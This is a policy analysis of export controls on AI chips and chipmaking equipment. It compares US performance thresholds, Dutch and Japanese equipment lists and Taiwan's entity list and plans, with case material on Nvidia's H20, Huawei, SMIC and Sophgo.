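The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, a little over 1 per cent below the threshold of 2,400. A chip with a TPP above 1,600 still falls in the lower tier if its density reaches 3.2, but the H20's density is only 2.9. Its large die lowers that figure. Nvidia based the H20 on the same silicon as the H100 and disabled much of it, but the disabled parts still count towards the area. The same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have put the chip on the list.

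Nvidia designed the A800 to fall outside the 2022 rule by slowing its connection to other chips, while keeping the A100's full processing performance. Chip designers can legitimately aim just below any fixed threshold. This does less damage to the control when the threshold measures what buyers need.

The 2023 US performance limits only partly restricted what Nvidia's H20 chip could do. Its total processing performance (TPP) is less than a sixth of the H100's, a heavy loss for anyone training a large model. But its memory is larger and faster than the standard H100's, and running a finished model often depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory than on how quickly it can do arithmetic. The 2023 formulas do not count memory. In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or connection speeds.

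### American policy in late 2026

In January 2026 the United States moved licence applications for certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing performance and better memory, falls within those limits, but the B300 chips in the Keelung servers do not. The United States also put a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips. 이, 황 and 안 (2026), in *경제안보 Review*, a South Korean foreign ministry periodical, describe the result as a combination of export controls and tariffs. The 2023 thresholds still decided which chips needed a licence, so exporters still needed one for the H200.

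Stan (2026) reports in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* that since 19 November the United States has required a licence for certain advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries. The rule is meant to stop smuggling and to restrict Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad, according to *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. Both articles describe new restrictions on where chips may go and who may use them, but neither mentions a new performance threshold.

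### Dutch and Japanese lists of machines

The Dutch and Japanese lists define chipmaking machines by their manufacturing precision or by what they do to a wafer, because TPP does not work for such machines. For lithography machines, one measure of precision is overlay, which is how accurately the machine lines up one layer of a chip's pattern with the layer below. The Dutch regulation of June 2023 covered immersion lithography machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, which in ASML's range meant the NXT:2000i and later models. It also covered some equipment for depositing thin films, and the protective membranes used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Extreme ultraviolet machines already needed a licence.

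In September 2024 the Dutch government extended the regulation to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States had been controlling some shipments of these machines because they contained American parts. ASML said it would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. Chinese buyers may have noticed little difference, but Dutch officials could now decide the applications. From April 2025, the regulation also covered certain measuring and inspection equipment.

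Japan announced in March 2023 that it would control 23 types of chipmaking machine, and it began to require export licences for them that July. Eleven are for depositing films on wafers, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. These categories reflect what Japanese companies make. Several supply essential equipment for steps that ASML's machines don't perform, though none has a monopoly on one crucial machine as ASML does. In 2024 Japan added items including quantum computers, certain scanning electron microscopes and technology for making the newest design of transistor.

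Japanese officials also divide an entry among several documents. A cabinet order names the type of goods, a ministerial ordinance gives the technical specifications, and ministry circulars explain how to read them. A May 2025 guide from Japan's trade ministry covers that year's amendments at all three levels. Some only clarify existing entries. One states that equipment for separating irradiated nuclear fuel is controlled only if it resists nitric acid, so makers of ordinary chemical equipment know they need not apply for a licence.

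The main additions in that package covered "important and emerging" technologies and took effect on 28 May 2025. More changes to this part of the list followed on 14 February 2026, according to the ministry's December 2025 guide. The same guide explains new rules on spray dryers and an export licence waiver for foreign competitors at international sports events who take home ammunition they obtained in Japan. Most of the work of maintaining a control list involves rules like these, and a government still has to do that work after it adds AI chips to the list.

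### Taiwan's borrowed lists

Taiwan uses the EU's dual-use list as its main one, so it has much less of its own to maintain. European experts draft the list, and European customers and suppliers recognise its codes. But the EU writes it for its own needs and assembles few of the world's AI servers, so European officials have had less reason to worry about these servers, which are the product that matters most in Taiwan.

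For exports to China, Taiwan adds the rule on 12 kinds of wafer-making equipment, which cover steps such as lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. This rule applies by type of machine, whereas the Dutch entry depends on a measurement. That is simpler for a customs officer, who can recognise an etching machine more easily than measure its precision. The rule covers old equipment as well as new, but no machine outside the 12 types, however advanced.

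Taiwan has also borrowed from the United States. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Taiwan adopted a separate list of high-tech goods for Russia and Belarus. *安永稅務焦點* (2026), a newsletter from the accounting firm EY, presents the list as one of several recent additions to Taiwan's controls. The first part of the list closely follows the American codes. Its opening entries cover water cannon for riot control, police batons, devices for executing people, leg irons and thumbscrews. The United States controls these goods partly for human rights reasons, and it is sensible to keep them from the Russian police, but few people would consider items such as thumbscrews high-tech. Including them does no harm, but it suggests that when a government copies a partner's list whole, it also copies purposes it may not have considered for itself.

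On 17 November 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs proposed a revision of its dual-use and military lists. The draft added 18 items, including quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, according to The Mainstream's *Taipei pushes for stronger safeguards on strategic tech exports*. The ministry approved the revision in February 2026, and it took effect on the 11th of that month, according to Global Trade Alert's database entry *Chinese Taipei*. This brought Taiwan's controls on quantum computers close to those of Japan, which had listed them in 2024. The revision did not settle how to treat AI servers, since the ministry was still discussing how to control advanced chips four months later.

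### Taiwan's plan for AI chips

That discussion became public in June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that officials were considering controls on AI chips for all customers in China (republished in the Taipei Times as *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). At the time, Taiwan restricted sales only to particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Taiwan would probably set a processing-power threshold, much as Washington does, but that it had not decided how closely to follow American policy.

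The ministry confirmed part of this, telling Bloomberg that Taiwan and the United States were still consulting on "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Investors responded to the report by selling shares in Taiwanese server makers that morning, and Asustek fell by as much as 4.4 per cent.

A week later the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that his ministry had begun amending the rules and would move quickly. But the changes also involved the authorities responsible for national security, science and finance, and he said the ministries would have to discuss them before they were final (TechNews, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026).

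Kung was more definite in October. On the 12th he said that some of Taiwan's controls "will correspond to American ones" because of commitments in its trade agreement with the United States (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). Four days later he confirmed to Bloomberg that Taiwan planned to put both AI servers and advanced chips on its control list, but he gave no starting date. Sending them to China in breach of the controls would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, an offence that the Keelung prosecutors had not had available. 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) adds, citing unnamed sources, that the government was still assessing whether to cover all the relevant customers in China.

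Taiwan had adopted none of this by 6 December 2026. In a statement that day, the ministry said it was studying wider controls on advanced chips and other high-tech goods and, as Stan reports, discussing the plans with companies. It did not say what the expansion would include, and Hürriyet Daily News notes that it did not answer AFP's questions. The government had committed itself to listing the goods but had published no threshold, and the plan's effect on companies will depend mostly on that threshold. Controls starting at a TPP of 4,800 would easily cover the B300 but not the H20, while a threshold of 2,300 would also cover the H20 and many other products.

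### Copying a partner's threshold or setting one's own

The practical case for copying the American thresholds is strong. Taiwanese server makers already have to know whether a chip falls under 3A090, because American rules apply to it wherever they ship it from. If Taiwan used the same formula, these companies could reuse the result. Prosecutors could also present a calculation that the industry already accepts, and smugglers could not exploit a looser definition in one of the two countries.

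Taiwan would also benefit from US work that it would struggle to repeat. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant public comments on its 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and consulted its technical advisory committees at length on the new parameters for chips. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that smaller companies might break it unknowingly or give up legitimate sales to be safe. Another put the number of affected parts, software and technologies in the tens of millions. BIS did not agree that the rule was so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations. If Taiwan wrote its own formula, with slightly different results, some of the confusion would return.

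If Taiwan copied American controls, it would also copy American mistakes. A country that had copied the 2022 entry would have let the A800 through until the United States corrected the entry and the country copied the correction. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that a Taiwan-based researcher has argued against automatically adopting every American designation of a company. The argument seems weaker for thresholds, because a chip's performance is the same in both countries, while Taiwan and the United States may judge the danger posed by a company differently.

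A government that copies another country's threshold can still set its own licensing policy. If Taiwan had already adopted the 2023 US thresholds, it could have kept refusing licences for the H200 after the United States relaxed its policy in January 2026. The Netherlands gained a similar say over ASML's older machines by adopting an existing US control.

A government that sets its own threshold has to consider how it affects consumer products. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,285, so the 2023 rule put it in the upper tier with the A100. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for China. The cheaper RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,100, higher than the H20's. A threshold low enough to cover the H20 would therefore cover the RTX 4080 as well, unless the entry also depended on the chip's purpose. Below a TPP of 4,800, the American entry covers only chips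 designed or marketed for data centres. That test depends partly on advertising, which is a slightly odd basis for a security control, but nobody has found an obviously better one. Taiwan would need to copy the test along with the threshold, especially because two of its server makers, Asustek and Gigabyte, also sell gaming cards.

The threshold also applies to each chip separately, although developers train large models on many chips at once. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100. They would train a model more slowly than their combined TPP suggests, because they lose time exchanging data, and they would need more space and electricity, but a company with enough money can accept these inefficiencies. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy, because chip designers can design for the new limit and more gaming cards would exceed it.

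Officials could instead count the total performance a customer buys. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did this for one of its exemptions, which let many buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about as much as 1,700 H100s. The exemption applied only to chips already on the list, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule before it could be tested. A similar count for weaker chips would require exporters to report sales that now need no licence, and officials to add up orders from buyers who may be hiding their connections to one another. A few large companies assemble most of Taiwan's AI servers, so Taiwan could probably collect the sales figures, but identifying the buyers would be harder.

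Taiwan has the best reason to write its own rule for chips that TSMC makes to other companies' designs. TPP describes the performance of a finished processor, and a contract manufacturer may have to rely on its customer for that information. In the Sophgo case, chips made by TSMC ended up with Huawei. BIS responded to this problem in January 2025 by presuming that advanced processors from contract manufacturers meet the upper threshold of 3A090. One way to rebut the presumption is to have an approved packaging company confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 54 billion in the A100. A packaging company can check a transistor count more easily than a customer's promise about performance. Since most of the world's advanced processors are made in Taiwan, its officials are better placed than American officials to decide whether 30 billion is the right number.

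## Entity lists: deciding which buyers need a licence

Huawei can use many products that fall below every threshold on a technology list, such as circuit boards, lenses and older chips. A government that wants to control those sales has to name the buyer by putting it on an entity list. Exporters then need a licence to send that company goods that other customers can buy freely. BIS (2024) describes the American Entity List as a backstop to its country-wide controls on China, because the list can require licences for lower-level technology going to particular organisations there.

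### Sanctions, denial lists and watchlists

Governments publish several kinds of list that restrict dealings with foreign companies in different ways, though newspapers tend to call them all blacklists. Financial sanctions go furthest. When the US Treasury puts a company on its main sanctions list, Americans must freeze its property and stop nearly all dealings with it, including payments. An entity listing restricts only the goods, software and technology that a company can receive. A bank can still hold its deposits and an importer can still buy its products, unless another rule forbids it.

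A denial list based on UN resolutions contains only names that the Security Council has agreed on. Every UN member must act on those names. But China has a veto in the Council, so no UN list will include Huawei.

The US Unverified List covers buyers whose honesty American officials could not confirm, often because they could not visit the premises. Exporters don't automatically need a licence to supply a listed buyer, but they can't use licence exemptions and must get a signed statement from the buyer. A warning list has no legal force of its own. Germany's export control office, for example, writes to companies in confidence about suspicious buyers.

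China has both an export control list and a watchlist, and in June 2026 it added 20 Japanese organisations to each (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). 蔡 (2026), a finance professor at Taiwan's Tamkang University, explains the difference in his column *【專欄】40家日企列管制名單 北京出口管制再出重拳*. Chinese exporters may not, in principle, send any dual-use goods to organisations on the control list, which include research institutes of Japan's defence ministry. Foreigners may not pass on Chinese-made dual-use goods to them either. For companies on the watchlist, such as the drone makers Terra Drone and ACSL, exporters may apply for a licence case by case if they submit a risk assessment and an undertaking from the final user.

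A government can also turn a ban into a licence requirement without removing anyone from the list. China prohibited dual-use exports to 16 American organisations in April 2025 and later suspended the measure. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters must still apply to the commerce ministry during the suspension, and that the ministry will license those who meet the requirements. For now, the 16 organisations are treated much like companies on an ordinary entity list.

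### What a listing does in Taiwan

Taiwan's list covers people as well as organisations, and its legal basis is Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act. Officials from several ministries meet regularly to revise it, according to a June 2026 notice from the International Trade Administration, part of Taiwan's economics ministry (國際貿易署, 2026). They work mainly from the sanctions and control lists of the UN Security Council and of friendly countries. Taiwan uses the Council's lists voluntarily, since it is not a UN member.

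A Taiwanese company must get an SHTC export permit from the administration before exporting to anyone on the list. Customs officers will not release the goods without one. The company needs the permit even for goods on no technology list, according to The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment*, and also when the listed company is the final user but not the direct customer.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells ordinary optical lenses to a distributor in Shenzhen, which will supply them to Huawei. The lenses are not on any technology list and the distributor is not on any entity list, but since June 2025 the manufacturer has needed a permit because Huawei is the final user. If the distributor does not disclose that the lenses are for Huawei, the manufacturer may not know that it has to apply, and the customs papers will name only the distributor.

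The Diplomat gives circuit boards, special chemicals, sensor parts and even USB drives as examples of goods that may now need a permit for export to Huawei. American rules do not cover all of these, so the Taiwanese listing probably changed more for makers of ordinary components than for TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei five years earlier. The administration's notice makes no exception for harmless goods. Officials could approve such goods in bulk, but they would have to decide which ones count as harmless, and small exporters would have to find out what they had decided.

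The entity list leaves much trade legal. Under it, a Taiwanese company can still buy from Huawei. It can also sell to a Chinese company that is on the American list but not on Taiwan's, provided that the product itself needs no licence and no end-use control applies. The list doesn't cover goods that the company makes at a factory in China, because they aren't exported from Taiwan and Taiwan has no equivalent of the FDPR. This exception may be large, since many Taiwanese companies have set up separate supply chains in China for their Chinese customers, according to The Diplomat. Allen and Goldston point out, however, that other laws limit what Taiwanese companies and citizens may do for China's chip industry.

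### Taiwan's additions in 2025 and 2026

On 10 June 2025 Taiwan added 601 names to its entity list, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. That date comes from Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List* (2025), although the economics ministry did not announce the change until 15 June. The additions brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025), and also covered organisations in Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar.

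Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC was the first time it had put such restrictions on major Chinese companies, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* (2025), though the ministry called the update routine. China responded by blacklisting eight Taiwanese defence contractors. The United States had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, about six and five years before Taiwan did.

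In September 2025 the administration added 279 more names and removed seven. It added another 213 in December, and in April 2026 it added 65 and removed eight, by Global Trade Alert's count. On 9 June 2026 it added 265 and removed 13, and 國際貿易署 put the total at more than 11,480. Taiwan added about 1,420 names in a year, at intervals of two to four months. It moved much more slowly on AI chips, for which it still had no threshold in December 2026.

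Few of those names seem to have much to do with AI. The June 2026 additions included Iranian drone and aerospace suppliers, North Korean financial and technology bodies under American sanctions, and Chinese companies that allegedly help others evade sanctions, according to 林 (2026) in *經部新增265實體管制 鎖定伊朗無人機、北韓金流網絡、中港轉運網絡*. The administration cites weapons proliferation and international sanctions as the reasons for the whole update.

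Those reasons fit an Iranian drone supplier better than Huawei, which is best known for its phones and telecommunications equipment. The listing is probably still lawful, because Article 13 refers to national security and international cooperation in general terms. But the word "proliferation" is little help to an official deciding whether Huawei may receive a shipment of lenses. If Taiwan's aim is to slow Huawei's AI chip business, the answer depends on whether the lenses will go into chipmaking equipment or phones.

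The Diplomat (2025) also published a warning that further direct restrictions by Taiwan would push China harder to make its own high-end chips. China already has plenty of reason to do that, and the Huawei listing probably added little pressure.

### The reach of American, Japanese, Korean and European lists

The United States can list a company for acting against its national security or foreign policy interests, a standard that covers almost anything a government might object to. Allied governments have narrower powers, partly because the multilateral regimes never created an equivalent of the Entity List for their members to copy.

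| | Grounds for naming a buyer | Effect on exports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National security or foreign policy | Licence for the goods specified in the entry, often including foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction |
| Taiwan | Weapons proliferation and international sanctions | Licence for goods leaving Taiwan, including unlisted ones |
| Japan | Weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Licence for unlisted goods unless a use in such weapons is clearly absent |
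| South Korea | Mainly UN and other international listings of traders of concern | Licence for unlisted goods as well as listed ones |
| European Union | No dual-use entity list; sanctions serve as the substitute | Whatever the sanctions regulation forbids |

Each entry on the US Entity List states which goods need a licence and how officials will review applications. For SMIC, BIS adopted a presumption of denial only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and said it would review other applications case by case. Taiwan's notices apply the same permit requirement to every listed entity. They are easier to read, but a Taiwanese exporter cannot tell from the list whether an application to supply SMIC with cleaning fluid has any chance of approval.

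BIS also lists companies in friendly places. *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* records the 32 names BIS added in September 2025, including 23 under China, one under Singapore and one under Taiwan. Taiwanese entities were also among the 80 additions BIS announced that March in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Taiwan cannot usefully copy the Taiwanese entries, because a sale from one Taiwanese company to another is not an export.

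Japan's list is partly a warning list. The trade ministry publishes it to help exporters apply the catch-all control. If a company is on it, the exporter must either rule out a use in weapons of mass destruction or apply for a licence. In October 2025 Japan widened its controls on goods that might go into conventional weapons, but it has not turned the list into a general one. Only about 7 per cent of the organisations on the American list are also on Japan's, according to a Taiwanese comparison that runs to the end of 2025.

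Allen and Goldston note that South Korea also has the authority to restrict named buyers. It does not appear to have used that authority against Chinese AI and chip companies, as Taiwan has, and a denial list that depends on international agreement would be a poor way to restrict them.

To restrict sales to a named company, EU governments have to use sanctions, which require the agreement of all 27 members. In October 2025 the EU's nineteenth package of sanctions over Ukraine placed tighter export restrictions on 45 more organisations, 12 of them in China or Hong Kong. The grounds for these restrictions are help for Russia's war, so a Chinese AI company that has never dealt with Russia would not qualify. The Dutch government can refuse a licence for an ASML machine going to SMIC because the machine is on its technology list, but it has no dual-use list of buyers to which it could add SMIC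 and so require every Dutch exporter to get permission before supplying the company.

### The DSET comparison of August 2026

Taiwan copies a large share of its entity list from the American one. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET), a Taiwanese think tank, published figures on that share on 28 August 2026. *Alignment and Challenge*, a DSET report by non-resident fellow Wang Tsai-yi, compares the two lists. Focus Taiwan summarised the findings and asked Wang further questions.

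By the end of 2025, 1,490 entities were on both the US and Taiwanese lists. Taiwan had adopted 55.36 per cent of the names that the United States added between 2018 and 2025, and 79.7 per cent of those it added between 2023 and 2025. The annual share jumped to 60.79 per cent in 2022 and has been above 70 per cent every year since. Wang links the jump to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Taiwan's growing importance in global supply chains. Of the 1,204 entities that both governments added after 2018, 82 per cent were Chinese or Russian. Many of the 1,204 worked in electronics manufacturing or technical services and had links to China's military modernisation.

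These figures imply that the United States added about 2,175 entities over the period and that Taiwan's list lacks about 970 of them. The 1,490 names shared with the Entity List make up only about 13 per cent of Taiwan's total, so most of the others must come from UN sanctions, other American lists or other governments.

The gap is widest for entities that the United States listed before 2022, because Taiwan did not review them when it began to follow American additions more closely. Wang gives the example of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker that the United States listed in 2018 and that was still missing from Taiwan's list in August 2026. A Taiwanese company can supply it without breaking Taiwan's end-user rules, though the sale may break another control, depending on the product. Wang cites reports that Fujian Jinhua could serve as an "underground fab" for Huawei, which would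 let Huawei obtain chips from a factory that Taiwanese companies may freely equip with goods that are not themselves listed.

Fujian Jinhua's history also supports Wang's main recommendation, to review the missing names rather than copy them all. The United States listed the company during a dispute over trade secrets belonging to Micron, an American memory maker, and argued that its production threatened the survival of American suppliers to the US military. In 2024 an American judge acquitted the company of stealing the secrets. Taiwan has no particular duty to protect Micron's market, and it would have been copying a listing whose original grounds had weakened. The company's possible connection with Huawei is a separate reason to list it, which Taiwan can assess for itself.

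Wang suggests that the International Trade Administration compare the two lists, focus on entries from before 2022, and add those prominent enough to matter for Taiwan's economic security. This would need no new law, since the agency made its large June 2025 revision under the existing one. She also argues that Taiwan should do more than comply with American policy, because its position in the supply chain gives it practical knowledge of where controls are hard to apply.

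Copying the whole American list would be quicker, and large Taiwanese companies already check their customers against it. But a Taiwanese listing can require a permit for every product, while the American entry may have been much narrower, so adding 970 names at once could produce many applications for harmless goods. A review makes sense if officials finish it. They could use customs records to find which of the missing companies buy from Taiwan, and review those first.

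Taiwan had also not adopted about a fifth of the American additions from 2023 to 2025, so old entries explain only part of the gap between the two lists. Some of these omissions may be deliberate and others may be delays, but the percentages do not show which. They also do not measure the importance of each entry, since Taiwan's adoption rate had already passed 70 per cent while Huawei, probably the most important name, was still missing.

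### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

A large company may have hundreds of subsidiaries, and a government has to decide whether listing the parent covers them. One solution is to name each subsidiary. China did this in June 2026 when it listed several units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and six companies in the OKI group, as 蔡 describes. Taiwan's list seems to work similarly, since Huawei's Japanese subsidiary has its own entry, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export compliance services. Exporters get exact names to check, but the list leaves out any subsidiary that officials missed or that the parent set up later.

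The United States used to treat legally separate subsidiaries this way too. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the licence requirement to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. The rule adds their holdings together, so if one listed company owns 30 per cent of a business and another owns 20 per cent, exporters need a licence to supply it. It also counts indirect ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the rule covers the factory, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only a quarter. An exporter who knows that a buyer has a listed owner, but not how much that owner holds, must find out or apply for a licence.

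The rule was in force for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce, and the timing supports this. On 9 November 2026, the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its own controls on the 16 American organisations for two more months.

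A government that copies the American ownership rule risks seeing the United States trade its own version away in negotiations, as it has already done once. If Taiwan had copied the rule in October 2025, it would have had to decide in November whether to drop it too, for a truce to which Taiwan was not a party. Keeping it would have left Taiwanese exporters with stricter ownership checks than their American competitors. That disadvantage may be worth accepting to stop Huawei from buying through its subsidiaries, but Taiwan would have to want the rule whether or not the United States kept it.

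An ownership rule is harder for exporters to follow because they must investigate shareholders rather than search a list for a name. A lens maker with 40 employees may be unable to trace a Chinese customer's ownership through three holding companies. A fixed percentage also encourages companies to stay just below it, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits on chip performance. A parent company on the entity list can reduce its stake to 49 per cent and keep control by contract, or have a trusted person hold the shares.

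Intermediaries with no listed owner are harder still to control, because the regulator has to identify each one before it can list it. On 23 November 2026 the US regulator, BIS, listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because it was worried about advanced chips being diverted through South-East Asia, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). Three had "Megaspeed" in their names. The listings applied from the same day, so the companies had no time to place last orders.

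The American rule of November 2026 on data centres applies when a data centre provides significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, whether or not those companies are on an entity list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers many more buyers than an ownership rule for listed companies, but it is also much less selective, since it treats a Chinese supermarket chain and a Chinese missile designer alike until someone reviews the application.

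### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

Sophgo, the Chinese design company whose TSMC-made chips turned up in Huawei's AI processors, was on neither the American nor the Taiwanese list when it ordered them. It denied any business relationship with Huawei. After the discovery in late 2024, TSMC alerted the American authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, according to The Diplomat. The United States added Sophgo and its affiliates to the Entity List in January 2025. It also investigated TSMC, and WorldECR reported in September 2025 that the company could face a penalty of US$1 billion or more.

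Huawei was not on Taiwan's list at the time either. If it had been, TSMC would have needed a Taiwanese permit, because the requirement extends to listed final users. But TSMC would have known to apply for one only if it knew that Huawei was the final user. The order came from Sophgo, so a customs officer who checked the papers against the list would have found no match. TSMC was already trying to avoid supplying Huawei because of American rules with severe penalties, and a Taiwanese listing would probably not have made it more suspicious of Sophgo.

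The Taiwanese listing might have made more difference after the discovery. Taiwanese officials could have used their own rule to ask who knew where the chips were going, and to question TSMC without waiting for the Americans. Since June 2025 they have had such a rule for Huawei. The Diplomat argues that this also makes the Taiwanese government answerable for future failures, which people used to see as a matter between TSMC and Washington.

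If Sophgo had been on Taiwan's entity list, customs would have stopped the shipments, but officials had no public reason to list the company before the chips were found. An ownership rule would probably not have helped, because Sophgo's known ties are to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, not to Huawei. Once the authorities knew about Sophgo, they could list it to prevent its next order, but they could not recover the chips Huawei already had.

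TSMC's engineers were best placed to notice something earlier because they could see the design. Sophgo was a small company ordering a large AI processor, and that alone might have justified asking who would buy it. A rule that covered advanced chips for every Chinese customer would have required TSMC to ask, and a licensing officer would have seen the answers.

American policy since the case has shifted from naming suspicious customers towards naming trusted ones. Contract manufacturers can rebut the January 2025 presumption about their advanced chips if the designer has approved or authorised status. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed how they can rebut it for other designers. An invented company gains nothing by being unknown under such a system. The system is also harder on honest start-ups, because one with a good design and no track record looks much like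 Sophgo did and has to persuade the authorities that it is different before a factory will make its first chip.

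## Publishing the entity list: notice, reasons and appeals

Taiwan mostly leaves it to exporters to find out which companies are on its entity list. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Directions to Identify Companies Implementing the Internal Compliance Program* (2024), companies can get easier permits by showing that they check their own sales properly. They must compare the parties to each transaction with the entity list on the trade agency's website and, if they find a match, turn down the order or apply for a permit. How well these checks work depends on what the agency publishes and when.

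### What exporters need besides a name

Suppose a Taiwanese exporter gets an order from a company with a common Chinese name that has several English spellings. An address or an alias would show whether this is the company on the list or another with the same name. The exporter may also need the date of the entry, to know whether it applied when an earlier shipment left, and its legal ground, to know which law a court would apply. The exporter could infer from the reasons for the entry which products worry officials, and the listed company could learn what it has to change.

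Taiwan makes its entity list easy to obtain. The list is free on the official data page, *List of entities for the export of strategic high-tech goods* (2019), which gives the update times as noon and 5 p.m. every day. Each record has a number and a name, and may also have an address, a passport number or a ship's number. An October 2020 copy on a Taiwanese research data site, NCHC (2020), has similar columns but none for the date of listing, the legal ground or the reason.

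An exporter can't tell from Taiwan's file which names are new. OpenSanctions, which collects sanctions lists from many governments, downloads the file daily and keeps its own record of changes. But businesses have to buy a licence to use that data, so a small exporter may have to pay for the list's history, even though the government publishes the list itself for free.

Entries in the American Entity List contain more detail. Besides names, aliases and addresses, each gives the goods that need a licence, the policy for reviewing applications and the Federal Register notice that created the entry. Officials also publish corrections in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In its September 2025 update, BIS removed two addresses from a Russian entry and fixed typing errors in 27 others, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. expands entity list to counter military support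 and trade diversion* (2025). Such corrections matter because an exporter's search can miss a misspelt name.

Japan's trade ministry lists each organisation's country, name and aliases, and the type of weapon that concerns officials. The reason is very short, but a pump maker can at least see whether officials are worried about chemical weapons or missiles.

| | Taiwan | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
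| Identity | Name, sometimes with an address, passport number or ship's number | Name, aliases and country | Name, aliases and addresses |
| Date and legal ground | In the notice for each batch, not in the file | In the notice for each revision | In the official notice cited in each entry |
| Reasons | General grounds for the whole batch | Type of weapon | Short explanation in the official notice |
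| Record of changes | Separate list with the June 2026 update | Announcement of each revision | Federal Register notices |
| Data file | Yes, updated twice a day | Downloadable list | Yes, combined with other US lists |
| Notice to exporters | Website, press releases and briefings | Website and press releases | Federal Register |
| Criteria for listing | None in the export regulations | Concern about weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | A standard, with examples, in the regulations |
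| Route to removal | No procedure in the export regulations | No procedure in the list | Written request to a committee |
| Licensing statistics | Permits issued, by office and period | No figures for listed buyers | Overall figures, and occasional figures for listed buyers through Congress |

Outsiders can't tell how strict an entity list is without licensing statistics. The Taiwanese dataset *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證按年簽證件數統計* (洪, 2016) counts the permits that each office issued in each period. It does not show how many exporters applied to supply listed companies or how many applicants officials refused.

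The US Entity List alone does not show how much listed companies can still buy from America. In October 2021 Congress released data on licences for Huawei and SMIC, both then on the list. In less than six months BIS had approved 113 licences worth US$61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly US$42 billion for SMIC's. Actual sales were probably lower, because companies often ship less than a licence allows.

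Statistics can also show how officials reach their decisions. According to a report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, American departments that disagreed about licences sent 336 applications to an interagency committee in fiscal year 2017. The interagency committee decided 112 without consensus, approving 66 and refusing 46. In 18 cases it decided against the majority of departments, which it could do because its chair, a Commerce Department official, normally has the final word. The report used these numbers to argue that Commerce was overriding the other departments. A yearly count of permits would not be enough to make or rebut that argument about Taiwan.

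### Taiwan's update of June 2025

Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its list on Tuesday 10 June 2025 but did not explain the change until Sunday 15 June (MLex, *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list*, 2025). In between, the updated list was on the International Trade Administration's website. The Taipei Times reported that the names were visible there on Saturday, although the agency had made no public announcement. Bloomberg reported the change on Sunday, and the agency issued its statement later that day (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list*, 2025).

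An exporter that checked the current list before every shipment could have found Huawei during those five days and applied for a permit, and companies with screening software may well have done so. But a small manufacturer that last checked in May had little reason to look again, since Taiwan had never listed a leading Chinese technology company. If it had looked, it would have had to notice 601 new names among 10,844.

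Even a careful exporter could not have known why Huawei was on Taiwan's list or how officials would treat an application. Sunday's statement helped only a little, because it gave the same grounds for all 601 names: "the prevention of arms proliferation and other national security considerations", as translated in Business Recorder's *Taiwan adds Chinese tech champions to export control list*.

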